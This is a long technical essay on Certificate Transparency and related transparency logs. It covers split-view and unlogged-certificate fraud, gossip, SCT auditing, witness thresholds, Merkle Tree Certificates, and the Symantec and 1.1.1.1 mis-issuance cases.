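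Chrome began accepting timestamps from static logs in March 2025, on condition that each certificate also had one from an RFC 6962 log. Google wanted a fallback in case the new software failed and time for monitors to adapt to the new format. By November, three operators had static logs that Chrome recognised. DeBlasio (2025) then proposed in *Discussion* to drop the condition, and Chrome's current policy no longer contains it. Apple still required one timestamp from an RFC 6962 log in April 2026, according to a Sectigo engineer's reply to Valsorda, so a certificate authority whose customers wanted their sites to work on iPhones could not yet rely on static logs alone.

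Let's Encrypt closed its old logs in February 2026 and began to prefer static ones a month later. Valsorda found in April that the other large certificate authorities still mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Google's certificate authority expected to start using static logs in the second half of the year.

### Rescorla's case against the tree

Rescorla argues that Certificate Transparency is much weaker than its specification suggests and that most of its cryptography achieves nothing. He says full transparency would require the authority to publish every certificate, the owner of each domain to look for certificates it did not request, and the browser to confirm that a certificate is in the log before accepting it. Without the browser's check, an attacker can use a certificate that the owner never had a chance to see.

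Browsers do not make that check because, according to Rescorla, certificates have to be issued quickly. A browser could check with an inclusion proof, but the log operator can supply one only after adding the certificate to the tree and signing a new tree head. If the operator did this once a day, websites would wait 12 hours on average for a certificate, whereas authorities now issue them in seconds. A shop that had let its certificate expire might be offline for a day. The designers therefore settled for a timestamp, which the operator can sign immediately.

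A timestamp shows only that the operator promised to log the certificate, not that it did so. Suppose a dishonest authority issues a false certificate for google.com, and two dishonest operators sign timestamps for it but never add it to their logs. Browsers will accept the certificate, and Google will not find it when it searches the logs.

Checking afterwards is also difficult. If a browser asks an operator for proof that the bakery's certificate is in the log, the operator learns that someone at that internet address visited the bakery's site. Hiding the question is possible but takes money or computing power. Websites could collect the proofs themselves and pass them on to browsers, but nobody has deployed a way to do this. Plans for browsers to compare tree heads, known as gossip, were never carried out either. And because the authority and the operators in this example choose the dates,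 they can make the false certificate look new whenever they use it. It would always appear to be within the merge delay, when even a genuine certificate might be missing from the log.

Rescorla concludes that the timestamps work as countersignatures. Two organisations besides the authority sign to confirm that they have seen the certificate, and they publish a list of what they have seen. Operators could provide the signatures and the list with a simple web service and no Merkle tree. He considers the tree an unnecessary burden because it makes logs fragile. An operator promises to add each certificate by a deadline and can never correct a mistake in the tree, so one long outage or one corrupted bit can put a log permanently out of use.

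He still sees some value in the system. Most failures by authorities are honest mistakes, and compulsory publication lets outsiders find them even if browsers check nothing. Deliberate cheating has become harder because the authority needs accomplices. He objects to the specification calling the logs "untrusted" when browsers have to trust them.

### What his critics changed

Emily Stark of the Chrome team and Ryan Hurst, who had worked on security at Google, disputed parts of this, and Rescorla summarised their replies when he revised the essay on 25 December 2023. Stark told him that Chrome does check a small sample of the timestamps its users encounter against Google's own records after the fact. Hurst argued that Google could stop requiring a timestamp from its own log because these checks let it verify that log operators were keeping their promises. In his view, Chrome's rules for operators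 have more to do with keeping the whole system healthy than with a need to trust the logs.

Rescorla softened his essay's original claim that Certificate Transparency had "more or less given up on public verifiability", revising it to say that the system provides "fairly limited public verifiability". He accepted that Google would probably learn of an unlogged certificate if an attacker used it often enough. But he maintained that a browser still accepts the certificate first, and that everybody else has to rely on Google to notice the problem and report it.

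Rescorla seems to be right about what browsers can establish for themselves, and the recent news about cryptography makes his point more pressing. Hashes protect a log's history even if its signature scheme fails, but a browser that checks only timestamps depends entirely on signatures. If Valsorda's inference about P-256 is correct, an attacker could eventually forge the timestamps of any log that signs with it. An attacker who also forged a certificate authority's signature would have a certificate that browsers accept, even if no log contained it and no operator was dishonest.

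His conclusion about the tree is less convincing, because monitors use it as well as browsers. Suppose an operator published a false certificate on Monday and deleted it on Tuesday. If the log were a plain list on a website, a monitor that had copied it on Monday would know what had happened but might be unable to convince anyone else. With Monday's signed tree head, the monitor can prove to anyone that the certificate was in the log. If the operator signed a hash of the whole list instead, anyone checking it would have to process billions of entries, whereas an inclusion proof takes about a kilobyte.

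Static logs have also weakened the argument about cost since 2023. The argument about promises mostly holds, because browsers still do not check that a certificate is in the log. That argument depends on the need to issue certificates within seconds. An AI inspectorate that granted a few exemptions a month could wait an hour for an inclusion proof and attach it to each exemption.

### Certificates that contain their own proof

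Google is developing Merkle Tree Certificates, which restore the check Rescorla found missing. The certificate authority adds each new certificate to its own log, then signs a fingerprint that covers a large batch, perhaps millions of certificates. Instead of an individual signature, the website gets an inclusion proof that links its entry to that fingerprint. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that a certificate therefore cannot be issued outside the tree.

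The main reason for the change is the size of post-quantum signatures. The ML-DSA-44 signatures that Chrome will use for this system are 2,420 bytes each, while today's elliptic-curve signatures are about 70. An ordinary certificate with two timestamps reaches the browser with at least four signatures: one on the certificate, one on the authority's intermediate certificate, and one on each timestamp. With ML-DSA-44, these four would add up to 9,680 bytes for every new connection. An inclusion proof in a tree of a million certificates takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

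The new certificate has two forms, and a website can use both. A standalone certificate contains the inclusion proof and signatures on the fingerprint, so a website can use it soon after the authority has logged it. A landmark-relative certificate contains only the proof, which leads to a fingerprint that the browser has already received from Google. It is much smaller, but a website has to wait for browsers to receive the fingerprint before using it.

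An authority could build a second, secret tree and hand out valid proofs from it, so Google's claim that nobody can issue outside the tree needs some qualification. To prevent this, Chrome relies on mirrors, which are independent copies of an authority's log whose operators also sign the log's fingerprints. Clements (2026) explains in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that a standalone certificate needs at least two signatures, one from the authority and one from a mirror that Chrome recognises. For landmark-relative certificates, Google's servers make sure that mirrors have copied the log before browsers trust it.

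A secret certificate would therefore require a dishonest authority and one dishonest mirror operator. Today it takes an authority and two log operators, or one outside operator if the authority runs a log itself. In that respect the new system is no stricter, and much depends on whether an authority may use its own mirror. The test rules that Clements describes require only that Chrome recognise the mirror. The improvement is that the browser checks that a certificate is in a tree that somebody else has copied, instead of accepting a promise to put it there.

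Chrome and Cloudflare were already testing the certificates on real connections in February 2026, with an ordinary certificate as a backup for each one. In May, Clements announced that authorities and log operators could apply from July to join a wider test, with support expected in Chrome 151. Google plans to begin public use with established log operators in the first quarter of 2027. In the third quarter, it intends to let other applicants join a new list of trusted authorities, limited to these certificates. Chrome has no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with post-quantum signatures, so an authority that wants to offer websites post-quantum certificates will have to use the tree.

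In this arrangement, the authority operates the log and outsiders copy it, so it is closer to an inspectorate that keeps its own register than today's certificate logs are. In the test, a log's entries must remain available for only 14 days after a certificate expires, and the certificates last at most 47 days. An inspectorate could not adopt this retention rule, because its exemptions stay important for decades.

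### The same rule for software

Software that downloads code from the internet has a similar weakness. An attacker who controls the source can send a doctored version to one victim and the genuine version to everyone else. Several systems now log the hash of each release and refuse code that does not match a logged hash.

The checksum database for the Go programming language has done this since 2019. When a project first uses a particular version of a public module (a package of code that other people publish), the Go tool looks up that version's hash in a log that Google runs. The tool verifies an inclusion proof for the hash and checks that the log extends the one it last saw. If the downloaded code does not match the hash, the tool stops. Cox described this design in 2019.

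Go's tool thus performs the check that browsers leave out. It can do so because the database can fetch and add a missing version while the programmer waits, and because most people mind less if Google learns which public modules they use than which websites they visit. Programmers can exclude private modules, whose names may be confidential. As with certificates, inclusion in the log does not show that an item is trustworthy. If the first published version of a module contained malicious code, every programmer would receive it with a valid proof.

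Sigstore applies the idea to software in general. Its developers created it after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A developer's computer generates a key for a single release. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, ties the key to an account the developer has logged in to, such as an email account. The developer signs the release and enters the details in a public log called Rekor. By default, Sigstore's standard tools reject a signature without evidence that it is in the log, and developers can watch Rekor for signatures somebody else has made in their name.

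Meiklejohn and colleagues extend this to AI models that anyone can download. Someone who broke into a publisher's account on a hosting site such as Hugging Face could replace a model with a harmful version. If publishers signed their models and logged the signatures, users could confirm that they had received the same version as everyone else. The researchers have released software for this, but earlier experience suggests that few publishers will use it voluntarily. Hugging Face already lets publishers sign uploads with their own keys, but they have done so for fewer than 2% of models. The main library of Python packages also offered optional signatures, but its maintainers withdrew them, partly because so few people used them. Maven Central, a library of Java packages, instead refuses to publish anything unsigned.

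Apple adopted a strict version of the rule for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the hash of each version of the servers' software in a public log. Before the phone sends anything, the server must present a statement, signed by its own hardware, identifying the software it is running. The phone encrypts the user's request only for servers whose software matches an entry in the log, so a server running an unlogged version that copied users' messages would not receive any. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it.

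Apple writes the software, runs the log and makes the phones that enforce the rule, so users depend on Apple to have built phones that refuse unlogged software. Google similarly plays several roles in Certificate Transparency. It is a certificate authority, runs logs and makes the most popular browser. But a website's certificate also has to work on iPhones, where Apple applies its own rules and list of logs. If Google stopped enforcing the logging requirement in Chrome, most authorities would still have to meet it for Apple's customers.

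## Detecting a log that cheats

Browsers that reject unlogged certificates force certificate authorities to use logs, but they don't make the log operators honest. An operator can sign a timestamp promising to log a certificate and then never log it, or it can present a split view, showing different logs to different readers.

To prove that an operator broke its promise to log a certificate, an accuser needs the signed timestamp and a full copy of the log, because no short proof shows that an entry is missing. The accuser recomputes the root from the copy, matches it to a tree head signed after the merge delay ran out, and shows that the certificate is not among the entries. A split view is easier to prove, because it takes only two tree heads that the operator signed for the same number of entries but with different roots. These take up a few hundred bytes, and anyone with the operator's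 public key can check them.

Stopping one fraud can push an operator towards the other. If browsers demanded an inclusion proof for every certificate, an operator could no longer hide a false certificate by leaving it out of the log. But it could show the victim's browser a tree that contains the certificate and show monitors a tree that doesn't.

### Why every proof still passes

Suppose the inspectorate's register has four entries, and the court and the parliamentary committee have both saved its root, h1234. The inspectorate now grants an exemption that it wants to show the court and hide from the committee. It adds the exemption to the court's version as entry 5a, followed by a routine visit, 6a. It adds two routine visits, 5b and 6b, to the committee's version.

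```
      Court's version              Committee's version

           R6a                            R6b
         /     \                        /     \
     h1234     h56a                 h1234     h56b
    (entries   /  \                (entries   /  \
     1 to 4) h5a  h6a               1 to 4) h5b  h6b
```

The court asks for a consistency proof and receives h56a. It combines this with the h1234 it saved and gets R6a, the root in its new tree head. The committee receives h56b, does the same and gets R6b. Both checks pass because each version extends the original four entries. The court's inclusion proof for the exemption passes too. When both versions grow to eight entries, the inspectorate can prove to each reader that the new root extends the last one that reader saw.

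The inspectorate cannot connect the two branches. Suppose the committee obtained R6a and asked for proof that its eight-entry log extends R6a. The proof would have to use h56a to compute R6a, but the inspectorate computed the committee's eight-entry root from h56b. The committee can therefore discover the fork only if it receives a tree head from the court's branch.

### Gossip between browsers

Gossip was part of the original plan for Certificate Transparency. The designers asked all clients to exchange at least their tree heads and left the method to a separate document. Rescorla calls this "vigorous handwaving".

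The IETF later tried to produce that document. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed three methods. Two use websites as go-betweens because browsers cannot easily reach one another.

In SCT Feedback, a browser saves the certificates and timestamps it receives from a website and sends them back on a later visit. The website passes them on to organisations that check logs. If an attacker used a false certificate to intercept the bakery's customers for a week, the customers' browsers would send that certificate to the real bakery once the interception ended. The bakery learns nothing new about its customers, since its cookies could already show that they had visited.

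In STH Pollination, browsers leave the tree heads they have seen at the websites they visit and pick up others, so that tree heads from different branches eventually end up in the same place. In the third method, a browser sends timestamps and tree heads directly to an organisation that its user trusts with them.

Most of the difficulty lay in protecting users' privacy. A timestamp identifies a certificate and therefore a website, so Nordberg and colleagues allowed browsers to return one only to the exact domain it came from. A tree head can also identify a person if few others have received it, so browsers were to share only recent tree heads, and none from logs that issued them too often. The IETF's *AD Review* of an earlier version found another leak. If a browser received a timestamp in one place and returned it from another without its user visiting the site again, it would reveal that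 the same person had been in both places. The 2018 version allows feedback only when the user is browsing the site.

As far as Rescorla knows, no browser adopted any of this, and the IETF lists the draft as no longer active. But monitors can easily compare tree heads, because they are a small number of permanent services. This would catch an operator that showed different logs to different monitors, but not one that showed every monitor the same clean log and showed its victims a different one.

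Readers can also look for a split view without talking to one another. *Safety in Numbers* (Gunn, Allison and Abbott, 2016) describes a method in which a group of users send identical requests at the same moment through an anonymity network such as Tor, and repeat this several times. The operator cannot tell who sent which request, but to deceive one user it has to give that user the false answer in every round. With *N* users, its chance of picking the same user again is 1/*N* in each round after the first, so its chance of success over *M* rounds is at most *N*^(1−*M*), or one in a thousand for ten users and four rounds. The method doesn't need the operator's cooperation, which makes it attractive for a public register. It would not help a committee that has to log in to read a confidential register, because the login would identify the committee to the operator.

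### Gossip between people who know each other

Messaging apps have an advantage over browsers because their users already send each other messages. Apple's iMessage uses gossip for its log of keys, and Rescorla considers this much more natural than gossip on the web. But the messages usually travel through the company that runs the log, so a company that showed Alice and Bob different logs could also alter or block the messages in which they compared them.

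*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026), published in October, describes a protocol that tries to solve this with users' own contact lists. At regular intervals the server sends everyone its latest tree head. Each user's phone signs the one it received and has the server forward the signed copy to the user's contacts and to those contacts' contacts. The server cannot forge these signatures. If it withholds a copy, the recipient's phone detects the gap and prompts its owner to check with a contact directly, for example by scanning a code on the contact's screen.

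This works as long as Alice knows Bob's real signing key, but people lose their phones and start again with new keys. The server could then announce a false key in Bob's name and sign anything it liked with it. In Fortress, Bob has to meet only one contact in person after a reset, to recover a trustworthy copy of recent records. His other contacts accept his new key after a majority of his contacts have confirmed it through signed messages. If one friend's confirmation were enough, an attacker who had stolen that friend's key could vouch for a false key, use that key to vouch for another, and so work through the whole network.

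Kucherenko and colleagues prove that either all users end up with the same tree head or at least one honest user obtains publicly verifiable evidence of the server's misconduct, such as two different signed tree heads for the same interval. They also prove that dishonest users cannot fabricate such evidence against an honest server. Their proofs rely on the assumptions that every user is always online, that the contact network never changes, that nobody resets a key twice within five intervals, and that an attacker has compromised at most one person in any user's circle of contacts. They acknowledge that the protocol is not ready for use.

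A fork would be easier to detect in an inspectorate's register, because its main readers would be courts, parliaments, newspapers and developers, which have websites and telephones that the inspectorate does not control. They could expose the fork in the example above by publishing the tree heads they had received.

### Chrome's spot checks

Gossip about tree heads cannot detect a certificate that the operator never put in any tree. Somebody has to compare the timestamps in use with the contents of the logs to catch that. Google researchers Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey, *SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency*, that only browsers reliably see these timestamps, so the same privacy problem arises.

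Browsers already solve a similar problem when they warn about fraudulent websites. They store a compressed list of dangerous addresses and contact Google only if an address seems to match. To check certificates this way, they would need a list of every logged certificate, because the suspicious ones are those missing from the log. In February 2022, Google's Xenon log held nearly 1.5 billion entries just for certificates expiring in 2021.

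Chrome therefore checks a sample. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes a design in which only people who had agreed to share extra security data with Google took part. When such a user's browser first received a certificate, it chose at random whether to send a copy with the timestamps to Google, which compared them with its own record of the logs. The browser stored the result of that choice, so repeated visits to the same site did not raise the chance of a report.

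According to Rescorla, Chrome later extended the checks to users with default security settings. Their browsers check a few timestamps with Google, using queries that each match many timestamps, so Google cannot tell which one the browser saw. The browser sends the certificate and the site's name only if the answer shows that Google should know the timestamp but doesn't.

The chance of catching a false certificate depends on how many people the attacker uses it against. Google has not published the sampling rate in these documents, so these numbers are invented. Suppose one user in five takes part and their browsers select one new certificate in 1,000. The probability *p* that a given victim's browser reports the certificate is 1/5 × 1/1,000, or 0.0002. The probability that none of *m* victims' browsers reports it is (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

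| Victims (*m*) | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.995% |

At these rates, an attack as large as the one that followed the DigiNotar break-in, which involved nearly 300,000 internet addresses, would produce about 60 reports, but an attack on a few dozen dissidents would almost certainly produce none.

The formula also assumes that the attacker chooses victims without regard to their settings and lets the reports through. Stark and Thompson explain how either assumption could fail. The attacker could watch a person's traffic for a while to find out whether their browser sends reports, and avoid targeting people whose browsers do. Or the attacker could block the reports for as long as the victim stayed on a network the attacker controlled. The first version of the design did not retry failed reports, though Stark and Thompson planned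 to add retries. They expected that a sufficiently determined or lucky attacker could probably always get round the checks, but with more difficulty.

As Rescorla objected, everyone else has to trust Google to do this checking. Google also runs several of the logs it checks.

### What the evidence can prove

In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (September 2026), Treitz and Künnemann formally analyzed gossip and timestamp auditing and found that only auditing removes the need for honest log operators.

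They modelled Certificate Transparency in Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a protocol or finds an attack that violates it. The model follows the usual Dolev-Yao assumptions, under which an attacker controls the network but cannot break the cryptography. Certificate authorities, log operators and monitors can all turn dishonest, separately or together. A dishonest operator can keep any number of versions of its log, but it cannot produce a valid proof of something false. Every certificate contains timestamps from two operators. The domain's owner tells the monitor which certificates are genuine.

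Under Treitz and Künnemann's strict definition of accountability, whenever a security goal fails, the evidence must identify every party whose breach of the rules caused the failure. It must never implicate a party that followed the rules. If the evidence implicates nobody, the goal must have been met. An earlier mathematical analysis covered only whether some responsible authority could be found.

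They apply this definition to two goals. Authenticity means that a browser accepts a certificate only if the authority confirmed that its contents were correct. Transparency means that once a browser has accepted a certificate, anyone who looks for it in either of the two logs will find it. In every variant they tested, a dishonest authority can violate authenticity and a dishonest operator can violate transparency. The variants differ in whether the evidence then identifies the culprits.

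With certificate logs alone, an honest monitor can hold authorities accountable for false certificates only if the log operators are honest too. Otherwise an operator can hide the entry for a false certificate, and the monitor won't find it or accuse the authority that issued it.

With timestamp auditing, the monitor no longer has to trust the log operators. Suppose an authority issues a false certificate for the bakery's site and an operator hides it. A customer's browser sends the monitor the certificate and its timestamps. The monitor sees that the key is not the bakery's, and the signature on the certificate proves which authority vouched for it. If that authority is an intermediate, the monitor also checks a public database in which root authorities must list the intermediates they have approved. If the intermediate is not listed, the root authority is to blame for certifying it without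 disclosing it. The operator's signature on the timestamp, together with the missing log entry, proves that the operator broke its promise to log the certificate.

With gossip, the customer's browser sends only a tree head. The monitor asks the operator to show that it is consistent with the tree head the monitor holds. The operator cannot, so the monitor can prove that the operator kept a split view. But the monitor has never seen the hidden certificate, which may be false, or genuine but hidden by the operator without the authority's knowledge. The monitor therefore cannot accuse the authority, or even tell whether the browser was deceived. Gossip makes operators accountable for violating transparency, but authorities remain accountable only if the operators are honest.

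The result for auditing is strong, but it applies only to certificates that browsers actually submit, which in Chrome are a small random sample. It also requires a single monitor that receives submissions from browsers everywhere and knows which certificates are genuine. A company can easily tell which certificates for its own domains are genuine, but Google, which receives the submissions, does not know whether the bakery asked for a particular certificate. In practice, Google can therefore prove an operator's broken promise more easily than an authority's fraud. The result for gossip assumes that browsers check an inclusion proof before passing on a tree head, but Treitz and Künnemann found no browser that does.

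A dishonest monitor can still defeat auditing by ignoring a false certificate it has received. Treitz and Künnemann tried adding signed receipts, which the monitor gives to browsers to confirm what it has seen. If the bakery later discovers the false certificate, a receipt can prove that the monitor neglected it. In the model, this makes authorities, operators and monitors all accountable even if any of them may be dishonest, but nobody has developed the sketch into a full proposal.

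Users outside Chrome's sample depend on the operators' honesty. Treitz and Künnemann count seven or eight trusted operators, depending on the browser. Because a certificate needs timestamps from only two of them, an attacker can choose the two most willing to cheat. The system is therefore safe only if at most one operator is dishonest.

Gossip would be more useful against an inspectorate that ran its own register. The inspectorate would be both issuer and log operator, so proof of a split view would also be proof against the issuer. It would not show which exemption the inspectorate had hidden. For that, somebody would have to produce the signed exemption, just as a browser submits a certificate.

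### Witnesses

Gossip and auditing expose a dishonest operator after a reader has accepted its tree head or timestamp. Witnesses can prevent a reader from accepting a forked log. Syta and colleagues proposed collective signing (CoSi), in which a large group of witnesses produces one joint signature on a statement. Gunn and colleagues objected that such a group needs its own infrastructure, which a new kind of log will not have when it starts.

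Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, simplified the idea so that witnesses would be easier to recruit. Their witnesses never talk to one another. Each deals only with the operator and with readers:

1. The operator sends the witness a new tree head.
2. The witness checks the signature and replies with the latest tree head it has stored for that log.
3. The operator sends a consistency proof between the two.
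4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new tree head and will sign it for readers.
5. A reader accepts the tree head once enough witnesses have signed it.

In the forked register, an honest witness that had stored R6a would refuse R6b, because the inspectorate could not prove that one extended the other. The witness doesn't need to read any entries, so it can watch over a register whose contents are secret.

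This work takes little storage or computation. A stored tree head takes up 112 bytes, and on an ordinary workstation Meiklejohn and colleagues measured about 6 microseconds to check a consistency proof and 90 microseconds to sign a tree head. They also simulated a worldwide network with a delay of a tenth of a second on every message. When the witnesses were reliable, which they expected certificate logs to have, enough of them accepted a new tree head in about half a second. With fewer and less reliable witnesses, this took about three seconds.

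Witnesses alone do not catch an operator that breaks its promise to log a certificate, because a certificate left out of every tree is also missing from the tree they sign. A reader can rule out both frauds by demanding an inclusion proof for a witnessed tree head. The proof shows that the entry is in the tree, and the witnesses' signatures show that other readers are seeing the same tree. An inspectorate that waited for an inclusion proof before handing over an exemption could wait for the witnesses' signatures too.

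### How many witnesses have to cheat

Suppose there are ten witnesses, and readers accept a tree head only if seven have signed it. To show the court and the committee different logs, the inspectorate needs seven signatures on each log's tree head, 14 in total. Since there are only ten witnesses, at least four must sign both. An honest witness never signs both, so the inspectorate needs at least four dishonest witnesses.

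In general, with *n* witnesses and a threshold of *k*, the two branches need 2*k* signatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both. A higher threshold makes a fork harder, but it also makes the log easier to halt. If *n* − *k* + 1 witnesses are offline or refuse to sign, only *k* − 1 are left, and readers cannot accept any new tree head. With ten witnesses, the choices are:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a fork | Absent witnesses that halt the log |
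|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The threshold has to be more than half of the witnesses. With a threshold of five, the inspectorate could meet it on both branches by showing one branch to five honest witnesses and the other to the remaining five.

Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same result in a different form. They start from the number of dishonest witnesses the system should tolerate, and for three out of ten their formula also gives a threshold of seven. But the three dishonest witnesses may refuse to sign, and then all seven honest ones must be online whenever a reader asks. Meiklejohn and colleagues do not consider perfect availability realistic. If the system has to tolerate only one dishonest witness in ten, the threshold falls to six, and witnesses need to be online only 70% of the time.

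The calculation holds only if all readers use the same ten witnesses. If the court counted signatures from one group and the committee from another, the two groups might have no members in common. Meiklejohn and colleagues left open how to replace witnesses safely. This matters more for an inspectorate than for a certificate log, because over thirty years some of its witnesses would probably close or lose interest.

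In Google's Merkle Tree Certificates, Chrome asks for a signature from only one mirror, so by the arithmetic above an authority could show different trees to two honest mirrors. The mirrors still protect readers because each keeps a copy of what it signs, and a monitor that read all the copies would find every certificate. An inspectorate could not rely on public copies for the secret parts of its register, so it would need to require enough mirrors' signatures to prevent such a split.

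### Witness networks in 2026

Recruiting ten witnesses for every new log would be slow, so several organisations now run witnesses that many logs can share. The Witness Network publishes lists of logs that have asked for witnesses, and participating witnesses load the lists automatically. According to Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, an operator that wants Geomys to witness its log applies to join a list, which the witness checks for changes every 15 minutes.

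The witness network is not yet ready for important records. In April 2026, Google had one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and was still preparing its production witnesses. It warned that the development witness might be reset without notice. A witness that has lost its stored tree heads has no record of which branch of a forked log it signed, so it could sign the other branch without detecting the conflict. Google said it would not reset the staging witness without a good reason, but nobody is on call if it fails. Geomys monitors its staging witness but has no phone alerts for it, and tells users to expect bugs.

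IPng Networks also offers testing and staging witnesses, and plans to support the testing one until December 2029. Each has a post-quantum ML-DSA key and a conventional elliptic-curve key. If conventional signatures become forgeable, readers will have to stop counting them towards the threshold.

The calculation about dishonest witnesses also assumes that they are independent. If one organisation controls seven of ten witnesses, it can sign both branches of a fork by itself. Google's TrustFabric team, which maintains the company's certificate logs, built an earlier network called ArmoredWitness. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes it as the first sustainable network for many kinds of log, but acknowledges that it relies on TrustFabric's reputation alone and would be stronger with more independent operators. Google, Geomys and IPng Networks are separate organisations,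 but all three also run certificate logs. Meiklejohn and colleagues had suggested that log operators could witness one another's logs, since browsers already require them to be independent. An inspectorate could use the same witnesses, but three organisations are too few for the threshold of seven in the example.

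## Who reads the log, and what they have missed

Witnesses can make sure that everyone sees the same log, but they don't read what is in it. Certificate Transparency therefore also relies on somebody noticing a false certificate after an authority has logged it. That person has to find the entry, connect it with the right domain, recognise that the certificate is false and tell an organisation that can act. Sometimes this has taken a few days, but in one recent case it took a year and a half.

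### What a monitor does

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, divide a monitor's work into collecting new entries from a chosen set of logs, indexing them by domain name, and looking up the names its users ask about. Some monitors offer a search page, and others send an alert when a certificate appears for a name the user has registered. A complete answer has to include more than exact matches because, for example, a certificate for every name under the bakery's domain would also work for the bakery's online shop.

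A monitor, like Google in its spot checks, usually can't tell whether a certificate is false, because only the owner of a domain name knows which certificates it ordered. A second certificate for the bakery's site might belong to an impostor, or the bakery might have moved to a new hosting company.

Andrew Ayer had this difficulty in January 2017, when he searched the logs for suspicious certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. Wilson reproduces his message in *Symantec*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker. Ayer found certificates for example.com, but had to ask ICANN, which owns the name, to learn that it had not authorised them. He thought it was hopeless to ask the owners of other names, such as test1.com, because many were speculators, so he relied on circumstantial evidence. Some certificates gave the applicant's organisation as "12" or "Test". Two of these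 covered the same 11 names, most of which had different and apparently unrelated owners who were unlikely to have applied together.

Such evidence is weaker than the evidence against a dishonest log operator. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) points out that an outsider can prove cryptographically that an operator has deleted an entry, but cannot conclusively prove that a certificate is false.

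### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, and *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery four days later. Symantec's staff had made the precertificate during an internal test. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to believe that anyone had used it against the public. It was in the logs because it was for an extended validation certificate, a type for which the authority also checks the applicant's identity. Chrome had required logging for that type since January, but not yet for ordinary certificates.

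After an investigation, Symantec reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec did another audit and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Sleevi was troubled that Symantec could not determine how large the problem was even after Google had alerted it. Google announced that Symantec would have to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, or Chrome might warn visitors to the sites of Symantec's customers.

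The certificates for example.com that Ayer found dated from 14 July 2016, six weeks after that rule took effect. The rule was a penalty for an earlier set of false certificates, and without it the ones Ayer found might never have become public.

The second set led to CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to approve certificates in its name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* describes what the browser makers learned by questioning Symantec. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the records of those overrides. Symantec had relied on outside audits to supervise CrossCert and three similar partners. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. Another partner, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor.

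An independent researcher with access to the logs thus exposed problems that years of audits had not corrected. But the logs were only a starting point, because they contained the certificates and not the checks behind them. Nobody could tell from a log whether CrossCert had telephoned an applicant. CrossCert's own records of some of those calls were incomplete, and Mozilla treated the gaps themselves as a failing.

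In March 2017 Google wrote that the number of certificates at issue had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Mozilla counts 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert. The 30,000 seems to be the total approved by CrossCert (more than 10,000) and the other three partners (more than 20,000). Those certificates were in doubt because the supervision had failed, but most of them may have been genuine.

### How browsers withdrew trust

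Browser makers had blocked DigiNotar within weeks, but Symantec was too big to block that quickly. As of January 2015, it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. Google feared that an immediate block would produce so many error pages that people would learn to ignore them. If only one browser blocked Symantec, users would tend to blame the browser. Google first proposed that Chrome reduce the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine over a series of releases.

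After months of public argument, the browser makers settled on a simpler plan, which Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out:

- From December 2017, new certificates for Symantec's customers had to come from systems that another company ran. Symantec chose DigiCert, and announced that it would sell DigiCert the whole business.
- From about April 2018, Chrome would refuse Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016.
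- From about October 2018, Chrome would refuse nearly all the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems.

*Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, confirms that Google carried out the plan in phases. Mozilla scheduled similar steps for Firefox. The dividing date, 1 June 2016, was when Google's logging rule for Symantec took effect. Outsiders could look up certificates issued from then on in the logs, but for many earlier ones they had to rely on Symantec's word.

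The sanction was severe, but the final block came three years after the false google.com precertificate. Chrome also made an exception for a few independently run authorities under Symantec's roots, whose certificates it continued to accept. According to Mozilla, only Apple and Google were still in Symantec's programme for such authorities by April 2017.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that finds the numerical address for a domain name. Millions of devices contact it by number, so its certificate has to contain that number as well as a name. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker who had one of these certificates and could intercept a victim's connection might have impersonated the service and sent the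 victim to the wrong websites.

All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs some of those logs, and it also runs a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates. Yet it learned of the problem only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons. The monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Even if it had, staff could not have kept up with the alerts, because Cloudflare manages so many names and had not built adequate filters. Cloudflare had also left alerts off for some of its domains because so many of them were unhelpful.

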